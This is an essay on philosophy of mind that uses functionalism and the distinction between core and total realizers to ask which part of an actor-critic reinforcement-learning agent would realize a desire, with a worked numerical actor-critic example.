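# Core and total realizers of desire in actor-critic agents

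## Desire, functional roles and the parts of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward later. Researchers call such a machine an agent, and many agents have several parts with different jobs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. If Dreamer wants diamonds, which part of it has that desire?

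There are four candidates. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to what happens at each step. The critic estimates how much future reward to expect from the agent's present situation. The policy, also called the actor, selects actions. The world model predicts what will follow from an action. In Dreamer, the critic, the policy and the world model are neural networks trained at the same time. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treated this design as the state of the art among agents that learn a model of their environment. Other agents have no world model, and the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), lists it as an optional element.

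There is a case for calling each of these parts the desire. The reward function defines what counts as success. The critic assigns high values to promising situations and low values to hopeless ones. The policy produces the movements. In Dreamer, both the critic and the policy work from the world model's encoding of the scene, and without it neither could respond to a diamond. An engineer could know exactly what every part computes and still not know which of them, if any, to call the desire, because that depends on what a desire is and what it takes for part of a system to realize one. Philosophers have written a lot about both questions, mostly with brains in mind, but nobody appears to have applied both bodies of work together to the parts of a trained agent.

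### Functionalism and multiple realization

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of what it does in the system that has it, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an admittedly crude theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that the body is harmed, a desire for the state to end, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. These typical causes and effects make up the functional role of pain, and whatever state plays that role in a creature is the realizer of pain in that creature. If stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, plays the role in humans, then it realizes pain in them. Some silicon state might realize pain in a Martian.

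Behaviourists had earlier tried to define mental states solely by dispositions to behave. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, recounts the objection that no behaviour follows from a desire alone. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if he knows what it is and does not mistake it for a tube of axle grease, and only if reaching would not frustrate a stronger desire, such as to get thinner. Functionalists therefore define mental states by their relations to each other as well as to stimuli and behaviour, and they take these states to be real internal causes of what a creature does. Looking for desires inside an agent makes sense only if desires are internal causes.

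The philosopher David Lewis showed how to write such definitions without going in a circle. One takes the whole psychological theory, replaces each mental term with a variable, and claims that there are states which stand in the relations described. Block's toy example is a theory on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. With the mental words gone, it becomes:

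$$\exists x_1 \exists x_2\,(\text{pin pricks cause } x_1;\ x_1 \text{ causes } x_2 \text{ and loud noises};\ x_2 \text{ causes a wrinkled brow})$$

Logicians call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. A creature is in pain if it has a state that occupies the place of $x_1$. The terms are defined together, so on a theory where desires work with beliefs, nothing in an agent can occupy the place of desire unless something also occupies the place of belief. The formula doesn't restrict what the occupants are made of.

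On some views of the mind, desires belong to the whole agent, so the question of which part has them does not arise. In the machine-state functionalism of the 1960s, which Hilary Putnam developed from the idea of a Turing machine, a mental state is a state of the entire machine at a moment. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson also treat desires as states of the whole organism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains. On their view, an organism has a desire because its behaviour warrants our interpreting it as having one.

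Multiple realization, the thesis that one role can have many different realizers, complicates matters for functionalists who do look for internal states. Putnam used it in 1967 against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state. His argument, as reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, is that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly, and that if many physical kinds can realize pain, it cannot be identical with any one of them. Lewis replied that such identities hold relative to a kind of creature, so pain might be one thing in people and another in molluscs. Similarly, there is no contradiction in saying that the winning lottery number is 03 this week and was 61 last week. Later defenders of this reply pointed to temperature, which is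 mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a plasma.

Whether Putnam or Lewis is right, a finding about Dreamer would not automatically apply to an agent with different parts. An agent with no critic might have the same desire with a different realizer. So the claim that the critic realizes desire can hold at most for one kind of architecture, and perhaps not even for that. Terence Horgan suggested that different neural states might realize the same kind of mental state within one person at one moment, and if that is possible in brains, it is also possible in networks.

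### The role or the state that plays it

Role functionalists and realizer functionalists can agree that C-fibre stimulation plays the pain role in human beings and still disagree about what pain is. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-order state of having some state that plays the role, whereas realizer functionalists identify it with the state that plays the role, which in human beings would be C-fibre stimulation. Block compares the case with a carburettor. One can hold that being a carburettor is a matter of doing a certain job, mixing petrol with air and passing the mixture on, or that the carburettor is the object that does this job, perhaps one type of object in a Mercedes and another in a Ford.

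Both positions have a drawback. If pain is the realizer, then a human and a Martian whose states play the same role do not literally share a mental state, and the idea that they do was a large part of functionalism's appeal. Role functionalists have trouble with causation. If a neural event fully explains why someone who stubs a toe winces, the higher-order state of having some such event seems to have nothing left to cause. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem. According to the textbook that contains the chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, only realizer states have the causal powers that we intuitively attribute to mental states, but a realizer state could have played a different role, so it is not essentially a pain.

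Block thinks the two camps disagree less than their members suppose. Realizer functionalists also have to grant that what all pains have in common is their causal role, and Lewis, the best known of them, accepted that *having* pain is having a state with the right role. The camps still disagree about what the word "pain" refers to.

This remaining difference matters when we ask how desires relate to the parts of an agent. A realizer functionalist can take the sentence "this state of the critic is the desire" as literally true, whereas for a role functionalist the desire is a property of the agent, which the critic's state could at most realize. One can still study where desires are realized without taking sides. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) argues that human desires are states of the brain's reward system but deliberately leaves open whether they are identical with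 their neural realizers.

As William Lycan pointed out, a realizer may itself be a functional state relative to a lower level of description. A critic is a good example, since any network that estimates future reward in the right place in the system would be one, whatever its weights or hardware. Philosophers also distinguish a state's core realizer, the part most distinctive of it, from its total realizer, the whole system state that suffices for it. On this distinction, a critic could be central to a desire without being all there is to it.

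### What a desire does

To find what occupies the role of desire, we need an account of that role. Suppose that Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she will keep thinking about it, and it will seem to her like a good idea. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder (2004) identifies motivation, pleasure and reward as three features that everyone connects with desire in some way. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) describes a theory for each feature, on which that feature belongs to the nature of desire and the other two are merely normal consequences of desire.

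The most widely held theory of desire is the action theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This simple version counts too many dispositions as desires, since a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but need not want to. Most defenders therefore prefer a version on which the person is disposed to do whatever she *believes* is likely to bring the thing about. This version fits the functionalist pattern well, and Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, remarks that an account of this type defines desire by its role, along with belief, in producing action and not by any feeling. It may still exclude some desires, because people seem able to want things that no action could secure, such as never to have been born.

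On a pleasure theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to enjoy it when it seems to be so and to dislike it when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defended this view by arguing that we can conceive of creatures that feel but have no disposition to act, and that such creatures would still want what pleases them. Opponents answer that pleasure is an effect of getting what one wants, or perhaps a representation of getting it, and that an effect is distinct from its cause.

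Desire's role in reward learning is less familiar. A creature's behaviour becomes more likely when the outcome is better than its reward system predicted, and less likely when the outcome is worse. Schroeder defends the reward theory of desire, on which to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward in this technical sense. The theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might desire sunny days, which many people find hard to accept. Holistic functionalists count any internal state as a desire if it plays enough of the associated roles, rather than defining desire by a single feature.

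These features mostly occur together in people, but the design of an agent like Dreamer separates them. Motivation is most closely connected with the policy, and reward learning with the reward function and the critic, while no part has an obvious connection with pleasure. A person's theory of desire will therefore help determine which part looks like the desire, even before they consider the details of the agent.

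Two further distinctions cut across these theories. A father who wants his daughter to be well for her own sake has an intrinsic desire. If he wants coins only to feed a parking meter, that desire is instrumental. The same desire can be both, as when he also wants her well because worry costs him sleep. The difference is easy to lose in a critic. Take an agent that receives reward only for diamonds. A good critic will still give a high estimate at the mouth of a tunnel that leads to them, and nothing in the number itself marks the tunnel as a means. (Some of this literature also has the term "realizer desire", for wanting a particular instance of something one wants more generally, such as wanting to hold one's tongue as a way of being civil. It has nothing to do with the realizer of a desire.)

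Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Ben has wanted new skates for two or three months, but the desire is inactive most of the time, and it is then a standing desire. Nora's desire for tea is occurrent while it sends her to the kettle. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and regard the rest as dispositions to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire replies that standing desires help explain some events, as when a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to know what tea she could have there. In a neural network, the natural counterpart of a standing desire would be the trained weights, which persist when nothing is running. The counterpart of an occurrent desire would be the passing activity that the weights help to produce. Someone who locates a desire in the critic could mean either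 its weights or its activity.

### If the agent has desires

Whether Dreamer wants anything is a separate question. Butlin (2024), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, notes that systems of this sort are standardly called agents, but the label does not establish that they have desires. Having internal states that connect inputs with outputs does not establish it either. Block describes a drinks machine that moves between two such states as coins go in, and notes that one could label them a desire for a dollar and a desire for fifty cents. No functionalist believes that the machine desires anything. Functionalists make their claim about systems with a far more complex organization. Dreamer's organization is much more complex than the drinks machine's and much less complex than Nora's, and it is open to dispute how complex a system must be, and in what respects, to have desires.

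The question about the agent's parts is therefore where a desire would be located if the agent had one, and a person who doubts that any present system has desires can still consider it. The question does rely on functionalism, which has opponents. Block himself devised the best-known counterexample, in which an android's "brain" is the population of China, with each citizen doing the job of one neuron by telephone. The android behaves as we do, yet many people have a strong intuition that the system has no mental states like ours. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* attributes the intuition to the system's size, and compares us to a microbe in a human brain that can see only scattered entities exchanging signals. Some people who use this example against functionalism accept that the system has beliefs and desires, and deny only that it feels anything. Their objection would count against a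 functionalist account of pain, but it would not undermine the question about desire, at least for those who do not think that desire is a matter of pleasure.

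## What makes a realizer core or total

A C-fibre firing in a laboratory dish would not put anyone in pain. In a human being, C-fibre stimulation has the causes and effects of pain only because the fibres connect with a spinal cord and a working brain. Sydney Shoemaker introduced the terms "core realizer" and "total realizer" in *Some Varieties of Functionalism* (1981). As *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) recounts the idea, C-fibre stimulation is at best a core realizer of pain. The total realizer is a more complete state that has the core realizer as a part and suffices for pain.

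The idea fits the way Lewis defined mental terms. In Block's toy theory, where $x_1$ stands in for pain and $x_2$ for worry, the core realizer of a creature's pain is the state that occupies the place of $x_1$. That state alone can't make the theory true, because something else has to occupy the place of $x_2$ and the two have to cause the right things. The total realizer is the core realizer plus whatever makes the rest of the theory true.

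A realistic psychology would have far more clauses than this, so a total realizer in this sense is large. In *Reduce Them All*, Pober (2022) takes Shoemaker's total realizer to include the agent's entire mental state at the time. If Nora wanted tea while worrying about a deadline, the total realizers of her desire and her worry would then include the same mental states, and only their cores would distinguish them.

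### Wilson's definitions

Wilson works with something smaller than a whole mind. Let $H$ be the property or state that interests us, and let $S$ be the system that realizes it. $H$ belongs to an individual, such as an organism or a machine, but $S$ may be just one system inside that individual. He then defines the two kinds of realizer (he says "realization") as follows:

- A core realizer of $H$ is a state of whichever part of $S$ is "most readily identifiable as playing a crucial causal role" in bringing $H$ about or keeping it going.
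- A total realizer of $H$ is a state of $S$ that contains any given core realizer as a proper part and is metaphysically sufficient for $H$, which means that it could not possibly occur without $H$.

The non-core part of a realizer is whatever belongs to the total realizer but not to the core. Wilson presents his account of the core as a gloss and does not claim that it is exactly what Shoemaker meant.

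For pain, $S$ is the nociceptive system. It includes receptors in the skin, muscles and internal organs, the C-fibres and other axons, neurons in the spinal cord, parts of the brainstem and thalamus, and an area of the cerebral cortex. C-fibre stimulation is the core, and the activity of the rest is the non-core part. The same core can belong to several possible total realizers, because different states of the rest of the system can combine with it to realize pain.

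Wilson's most detailed example is a woman whose blood pressure is 120/80. The relevant system is her circulatory system, which consists of the heart, arteries, arterioles, capillaries, venules and blood. The core realizer is a state of her heart and arteries, say a strong heart and clogged arteries, because these most obviously determine the pressure. But they don't guarantee it, since a woman with the same heart and arteries who had just lost a litre of blood would have a different blood pressure. The total realizer therefore includes the state of the whole system.

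Her brown hair belongs to neither realizer, because it is not a state of the circulatory system. The oxygen in the air belongs to neither for the same reason, although without it she would soon have no blood pressure. Wilson calls the oxygen a background condition, which is something that must be present for her to have a working circulatory system but is not a state of that system. He gives the world's continued existence as another example.

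He sets all this out to attack what he calls the standard view of realization, which combines two theses. The sufficiency thesis is that a realizer is metaphysically sufficient for the state it realizes. The constitutivity thesis is that a realizer consists entirely of intrinsic physical states of the individual who has the mental state. So if Nora wants tea, on this view the realizer of her desire guarantees that she wants tea and lies wholly inside her.

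Physicalists have good reason to want the first thesis, because they believe that the physical facts fix all the others. If a realizer were not sufficient for the mental state it realizes, the same physical state could have realized a different mental state had the world been different, so it would not by itself determine anything mental. The thesis is also what remained of the older identity theory, which held that a brain state was both necessary and sufficient for pain, after philosophers accepted multiple realization and gave up the claim of necessity.

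Core realizers do not satisfy the sufficiency thesis, as the woman who lost a litre of blood shows. Wilson doubts that anyone believes they do, but he observes that writers on functionalism and reduction usually cite core realizers, as in the standard example "C-fibre stimulation realizes pain". Someone who says that a critic realizes an agent's desire is probably using the same shorthand. Nobody would expect a critic stored alone on a disk to amount to a desire for diamonds, or an isolated C-fibre in a dish to amount to pain. The claim has to be that the critic's state is the core of a larger realizer, so we need to know how much that realizer includes and what makes the critic's state its core.

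Strictly speaking, even a total realizer suffices only together with its background conditions, as Wilson accepts, because without them there would be no functioning system to be in the relevant state. This gives defenders of the standard view some leeway, which becomes important once realizers extend beyond the body.

### Realizers that extend beyond the individual

The relevant system may be part of an organism, as a circulatory system is, or it may include the whole organism, as in the case of fitness. An animal's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce, which a biologist might express as a 0.7 probability of survival or an expected 2.2 offspring. These numbers are defined only relative to an environment, so two physically identical animals can differ in fitness because they live in different places. The total realizer of fitness is therefore a state of the animal together with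 something like its niche.

Wilson calls a total realizer entity-bounded if its non-core part lies entirely within the individual who has the state, and wide otherwise. A wide realizer can satisfy the sufficiency thesis, but it violates the constitutivity thesis. Wilson concludes that for a great many properties, no single candidate satisfies both theses.

He thinks that propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, have wide realizers. The arguments for this began with Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. Suppose Nora has a double there who is exactly like her, apart from the water in their bodies. When Nora wants a glass of water, she wants H₂O, and her double, who has never come across any H₂O, wants XYZ. If that is right, two people can match in every internal respect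 and still want different things, so what is inside them is not sufficient for their desires. Many philosophers accept this conclusion, but those who think psychology should concern only what is in the head do not.

A mental state can have a wide realizer without having a wide owner. Wilson's belief that Paris is the capital of France is still his, even if its realizer includes relations between him and other people. Similarly, he says, a visual system can have lesions or a neurotransmitter imbalance, but it is the person who sees or hallucinates. On this view, if a desire's core realizer is a state of a critic, the agent would still have the desire, and it would be a mistake to say that the critic wants diamonds.

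In some cases the core itself extends beyond the individual, and Wilson then calls the realizer radically wide. His clearest examples are social actions, such as withdrawing money from a bank by signing a piece of paper. On his account, the core is the signing, which involves a pen and paper as well as the customer's moving hand. The non-core part of the total realizer includes much of the banking system, without which the signature would not withdraw any money. The withdrawal is still the customer's own action, since most of the core is something she does.

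One could reply that the core is only the movement of her hand, and that the paper, like the bank, belongs to the non-core part. The realizer would then be wide but not radically wide. Wilson's definition allows this reply because it ties the core to what we most readily identify as crucial, and a handwriting expert might well choose the hand. Wilson accepts that his opponents can reclassify particular examples, but maintains that the two theses will still not both hold.

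A more ambitious reply is to keep every realizer inside the individual and count the bank, the paper and the niche as background conditions. Wilson has a good answer to this. If we could put anything we like into the background, a single neuron firing could be the total realizer of a pain, the belief that trees are green, or a bout of anxiety, given the right surroundings for each. We would then learn nothing about what determines a mental state by calling something its realizer. He concludes that we cannot simply decide where a realizer stops and the background starts. The boundary depends on which systems there are, and we discover those, as anatomists discovered the digestive system.

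That works well for digestion but is less convincing for the mind. Wilson grants in a note that what to say about pain depends on one's theory of pain, because the theory specifies the system. If pain is a state of the nociceptive system, its realizer is entity-bounded. If common sense defines pain by a web of causes and effects, some of them outside the body, its realizer is wide. Oddly, if one Ramsey sentence defines every mental state at once, a single state with a wide realizer makes the total realizers of all the others wide too.

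What realizes a desire also depends on our theory of desire. If to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, then the total realizer in an actor-critic agent includes the policy, because the policy selects actions. If desire is a matter of reward learning, it is less clear that the policy belongs. Suppose the reward function runs as part of the game or the training software, and we count it as part of the agent's environment. If it also belongs to the total realizer of the agent's desire, then that desire has a wide realizer. If it is the core, the realizer is radically wide, and the most distinctive part of what the agent wants lies outside the agent. Some people will take that as a reason to reject the reward function as the core, while others may find it no stranger than the case of the bank.

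### Three ways to choose the core

Wilson's criterion for the core depends partly on what we most readily identify as crucial, which he says varies with our concepts, powers of perception, knowledge and questions. A cardiologist may focus on the heart, while a nurse treating a haemorrhage will focus on the blood, and neither is mistaken. This doesn't trouble Wilson, because he thinks the reality of a mental state depends on its total realizer. He remarks that he could have left cores out of his definition of a total realizer without changing much.

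There are at least two firmer criteria for deciding which part of an agent is the core realizer of its desires. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, applies the distinction between core and total to conscious experience. The total neural basis of an experience is sufficient for it. The core neural basis is the part of the total that distinguishes this type of experience from others, such as seeing a face from seeing a house.

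Block's main example is the fusiform face area, a region at the bottom of the temporal lobe. Researchers studied it by presenting a face to one eye and a house to the other. People see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the images do not change. Activity in the fusiform face area shifted with what people were seeing more strongly than activity in other visual areas did. That makes the area a good candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face, but it is not the total basis. Block has never heard anyone claim that activating a fusiform face area in a bottle would produce any experience.

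The rest of the total basis may be much the same for every experience. Block mentions evidence that it involves connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem, including the thalamus. Different general anaesthetics all seem to disable connections to the thalamus. By Block's criterion, these connections can't belong to the core, however essential they are, because they don't distinguish the experience of a face from that of a house.

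Pober describes the core realizer as the part of the realizer that is unique to the phenomenon. He borrows the face area as an illustration, but he is mainly interested in beliefs and other everyday mental states. On a common-sense description, beliefs receive input from perception and combine with desires to produce behaviour. An empirical psychologist might discover several systems that make this possible, such as one that combines information from the different senses before a belief forms and others that plan and execute the movements afterwards. Together with the belief state, these systems form the total realizer of the common-sense role. To find the core realizer, Pober removes the systems that integrate the senses and plan movements, because they also do other work. He identifies the belief with what remains.

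Pober calls this position hybrid functionalism. The common-sense role determines what makes something a belief, while the belief itself is the inner state at the core of whatever plays that role. He prefers the core to the whole because of multiple realization. He compares beliefs with devices that display words digitally, such as liquid-crystal screens, cathode-ray monitors, projectors and dot-matrix printers. The whole mechanisms differ greatly. A printer has a supply of paper and makes its pixels from ink, while a projector has a light source and makes them from light. But each device has a grid of points that it can mark or leave blank, and when part of the grid fails, the image has a gap. Pober argues that if we identify the display with the grid, all these devices belong to one physical kind.

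Applied to agents, Pober's position would make the critic a more attractive candidate for a desire. Two agents could have critics that work alike even though only one has a world model. Their desires are of physically different kinds if a desire is the total realizer, but may be of the same kind if a desire is the core realizer and the core is the critic. Pober's position does not imply that a critic in isolation would be a desire, however. He holds that a state is a belief because it is the core realizer of the common-sense role, and it can be that only in a system where something plays the role.

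These criteria can pick out different cores in the same device. Take a projector showing the word "tea" on a wall. It has a lamp and a grid of pixels that let the light through or block it. If the picture had gone dark an hour ago and a technician had replaced the lamp, she would most readily identify the lamp as the crucial part, so for her it is the core in Wilson's sense. Block's criterion depends on what distinguishes this state from the alternatives. If the alternative is the word "sea", the lamp and the wall are the same in both cases, so the core is the state of the few pixels that make up the first letter. By Pober's criterion, the core is the whole grid, including the pixels that are the same for both words, because the grid sets digital displays apart, while torches also have lamps and any room has a wall.

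Block and Pober differ partly because they have different comparisons in mind. Block compares one experience with another, while Pober compares beliefs with everything else in the mind. Both comparisons apply to desire. Nora's desire for tea differs from her desire for coffee, and it also differs from her belief that there is tea in the cupboard. Different things in her brain may account for these two differences. In an agent, the critic might make a state a desire rather than a belief, while the encoding that the critic receives accounts for much of the difference between wanting diamonds and wanting iron. The question "What is the core realizer of the agent's desire for diamonds?" would then have two good answers, so a person who asks it should say which comparison they mean.

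Both criteria also have weaknesses. Block's requires a list of alternatives, and the core changes with the list. If the alternative to a bright "tea" is a dim "tea", the core is the lamp. Once the list is fixed, though, there is a fact about which parts differ. Pober's criterion, uniqueness, doesn't need a list, but it is hard to meet. Block reports that the fusiform face area is active when people imagine faces as well as when they see them, so it is not strictly unique to seeing. Many parts of a trained agent also have several functions. In some agents the critic and the policy share most of their layers, and subtraction would leave only the critic's last layers, which compute nothing useful without the others. Another system might have no part that does only one thing, and by Pober's criterion its desires would then have no core.

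### Parts and background conditions

Whichever criterion we choose for the core, we still have to draw the outer boundary of the total realizer. Wilson's rule is that a background condition is not a state of the system. As a rough test, he says we would expect physiologists to describe the core and total realizers of blood pressure more exactly, but not to teach us much about the background conditions. This test helps when the limits of a system are already clear, but it does not tell us whether something belongs to the system.

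Block makes a related distinction between causal and constitutive conditions. Blood flow to the brain is only a causal condition of consciousness, while activity in the upper brainstem is more plausibly part of what consciousness consists in. Similarly, bananas need air and light to grow, but they aren't made of air and light. These cases are clear enough, but we also need a method for deciding unclear ones.

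Scientists identify realizers by intervening on a system. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, point out that cognitive scientists seldom use the word "realization", but that the idea is implicit in how they break a system into parts and investigate how the parts produce the behaviour of the whole. One of their examples is the action potential, the electrical wave that travels along a neuron's axon when the neuron fires. Voltage-gated sodium channels in the cell membrane are responsible for the first phase, when the voltage rises.

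In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for such cases, called mutual manipulability. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole can change the part. The sodium channels pass this test because the voltage no longer rises as it should when a drug blocks them, and they open when an experimenter makes the neuron fire.

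The test excludes background conditions and by-products. In the earlier example of the woman with a blood pressure of 120/80, removing the oxygen from the room would make her blood pressure collapse, but changing her blood pressure would not affect the air in the room. The oxygen passes only the first half of the test, so it is a background condition. The sound of her heart passes only the second half. It changes when her circulation speeds up, but muffling it would not affect her blood pressure, so it is a by-product. The amount of blood in her body passes both halves. A transfusion raises the pressure, and when the pressure stays high, the kidneys excrete more fluid and the amount of blood falls.

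Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a serious objection to the second half. We can change the woman's blood pressure only by changing some part of her circulatory system. A doctor can give her a drug that narrows her arteries, or she can run up the stairs so that her heart beats faster. If a total realizer suffices for the pressure, the pressure cannot change while the whole realizer stays the same. But on the theory of causation behind Craver's test, an intervention should act on the thing under study and affect other things only through it. An intervention that acts on several things at once is "fat-handed", and it can't show which of them affected which. So when the neuron fires and the channels open, we have not shown that a change in the whole changed the parts, because our intervention changed both.

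This is a problem if the test is meant to define what a component is, but less of a problem if passing it only counts as good evidence that something is a component. To use the test this way, we can give a system its ordinary input, see which internal activities change along with its behaviour, and then disrupt each of them to see whether the behaviour is impaired. The sodium channels still pass and the oxygen in the room still fails, though some borderline cases will stay borderline.

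An agent's power supply is a background condition. If someone unplugs the computer, the critic stops estimating anything, but training the agent towards a different goal doesn't change the mains voltage. Wilson and Craver distinguish the material that makes up an entity, as steel makes up a corkscrew, from the organized parts and activities that explain what it does. The chips are material in this sense. The critic consists of them while it runs, so they are neither a further part alongside it nor a background condition.

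The learning procedure, which adjusts the agent's weights based on experience, is harder to classify. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, an action theorist can treat the procedure as part of the desire's history, just as sunlight is part of a banana's history. A reward theorist who defines desire by its role in learning can't exclude the procedure so easily, because an agent that has stopped learning may no longer have anything that plays that role.

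## What the critic, policy and world model compute

Whether a desire could persist after learning stops depends partly on which parts of the agent still run. In the simplest actor-critic agents, the policy still runs but the critic does not. Sutton and Barto call their algorithm for such an agent "one-step actor-critic", and many larger systems build on it.

### The one-step actor-critic algorithm

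At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. If the rewards from now on are $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, their discounted sum is the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

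The critic stores an estimate $V(s)$ of the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent goes on acting as it does now. After each step, the algorithm compares this estimate with a better-informed one, which consists of the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The difference is the prediction error $\delta$:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the step ends the episode, $V(s')$ is 0. A positive $\delta$ means that the step turned out better than the critic's estimate, and a negative $\delta$ that it turned out worse. The algorithm then moves the estimate some of the way towards the better-informed figure:

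$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha_V\,\delta$$

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left. The critic's step size $\alpha_V$ scales the correction.

The policy stores a number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state. Sutton and Barto call these numbers preferences, but the word is only a label here and does not imply that the agent prefers anything. A formula called the softmax turns them into $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

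$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

The sum runs over all the actions $b$ available in $s$. Equal preferences give equal probabilities, and raising one preference makes that action more likely at the expense of the others. Once the agent has taken action $a$, the algorithm adjusts the preference for every action $b$ in that state:

$$\theta(s,b) \leftarrow \theta(s,b) + \alpha_\pi\,\delta\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{b=a} - \pi(b|s)\big)$$

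Here $\alpha_\pi$ is the policy's step size, and $\mathbf{1}_{b=a}$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the rest. A positive $\delta$ therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, and a negative one makes it less likely. The bracket is the derivative of $\ln \pi(a|s)$ with respect to $\theta(s,b)$, and it shrinks as the action becomes certain. (Sutton and Barto also multiply this update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. That makes no difference in the example below.)

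In a large agent, neural networks replace these tables. The same $\delta$ adjusts the networks' weights, so what the agent learns in one state also affects its estimates and actions in similar states.

### A fork with two rooms

Suppose an agent starts at a fork, F, from which it can go left to room B or right to room E. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving B, and 0 for leaving E or entering either room. Leaving either room ends the episode. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The critic's current estimates are $V(F) = 0.4$, $V(B) = 0.8$ and $V(E) = 0.1$. The policy's preferences for left and right at F are both 0, so the agent is equally likely to go either way. The critic's step size is 0.5 and the policy's is 1.

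The agent happens to go left. The prediction error is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.32$$

so $V(F)$ rises to $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.56$. The preference for left rises by $0.32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.16$, and the preference for right falls by the same amount. The new probability of going left is

$$\pi(\text{left}|F) = \frac{e^{0.16}}{e^{0.16} + e^{-0.16}} \approx 0.579$$

Next the agent leaves B and receives a reward of 1. The error is $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and $V(B)$ rises to 0.9. The policy does not change at this step, because leaving is the only action in B, so its probability is already 1.

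If the agent had gone right instead, $\delta$ would have been $0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.31$. The estimate for F would have fallen to 0.245, and the probability of going left would have risen to about 0.577. So the agent can learn to favour the left-hand room from a visit to the right-hand one.

On the trip to the left, the policy changed before any reward had arrived. The reward for entering B was 0, so the change depended entirely on the critic's estimates. Correcting an earlier estimate with a later one is called bootstrapping, and Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for estimates that do it. They do not count a method as actor-critic if it waits for the end of the episode and subtracts $V(F)$ from the return the agent got. On this trip such a method would compute $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ and would not use the estimate for B. $V(F)$ would serve only as a baseline, which makes learning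 less noisy but does not, on average, affect which way the policy moves. So even agents that all estimate future reward can differ greatly in how much those estimates influence what the policy learns.

The critic's estimates also depend on the policy. With the same rooms and rewards, the correct value for F would be 0.45 if the agent went left half the time and 0.9 if it always went left.

In this algorithm, the critic trains the policy but does not choose the action. The choice at F depends only on the two preferences stored there, and the algorithm computes $\delta$ afterwards, when the agent is already in the next room. Suppose someone overwrites $V(B)$ with $-10$ after the first trip to the left. The agent still chooses left with probability 0.579 on the next trip and, if learning has stopped, on every later trip. If learning continues, the false estimate has an effect only after the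 agent goes left again. The prediction error is then $-9.56$, and the probability of going left drops below one in two thousand.

An agent could not choose between left and right using this critic alone, because the critic stores a value for each room but no information about which action leads to which room. Other critics estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses such a critic and adjusts each preference by the difference between the action's value and the average value under the current policy. With the original estimates, left would be worth 0.72 and right 0.09. The average is 0.405, so left is 0.315 above it and right is 0.315 below. An agent with this kind of critic could take the action with the highest $Q$ and do without a separate policy, but in the actor-critic version the critic only "provides learning signals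 to guide updates of the actor".

### Critics that run only in training

The table compares this design with three others. It leaves out the encoding of what the agent observes, which all of them need.

| Design | What the critic does | What selects actions after training | What computes the reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | Trains the policy | Policy | The environment, or a separate reward model |
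| Dreamer | Trains the policy on imagined trajectories | Policy | A learned predictor inside the agent |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Evaluates positions during a search | Search that uses policy, critic and model | The game; MuZero also predicts rewards in its search |
| Group-relative training | There is no learned critic | Policy | A verifier or a separate reward model |

In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and they include the computation of reward even when it happens inside a robot's or an animal's body. On their account, the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also describe a neural-network version in which the reward goes to the critic's side of the network and the policy receives only $\delta$, not the reward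 itself.

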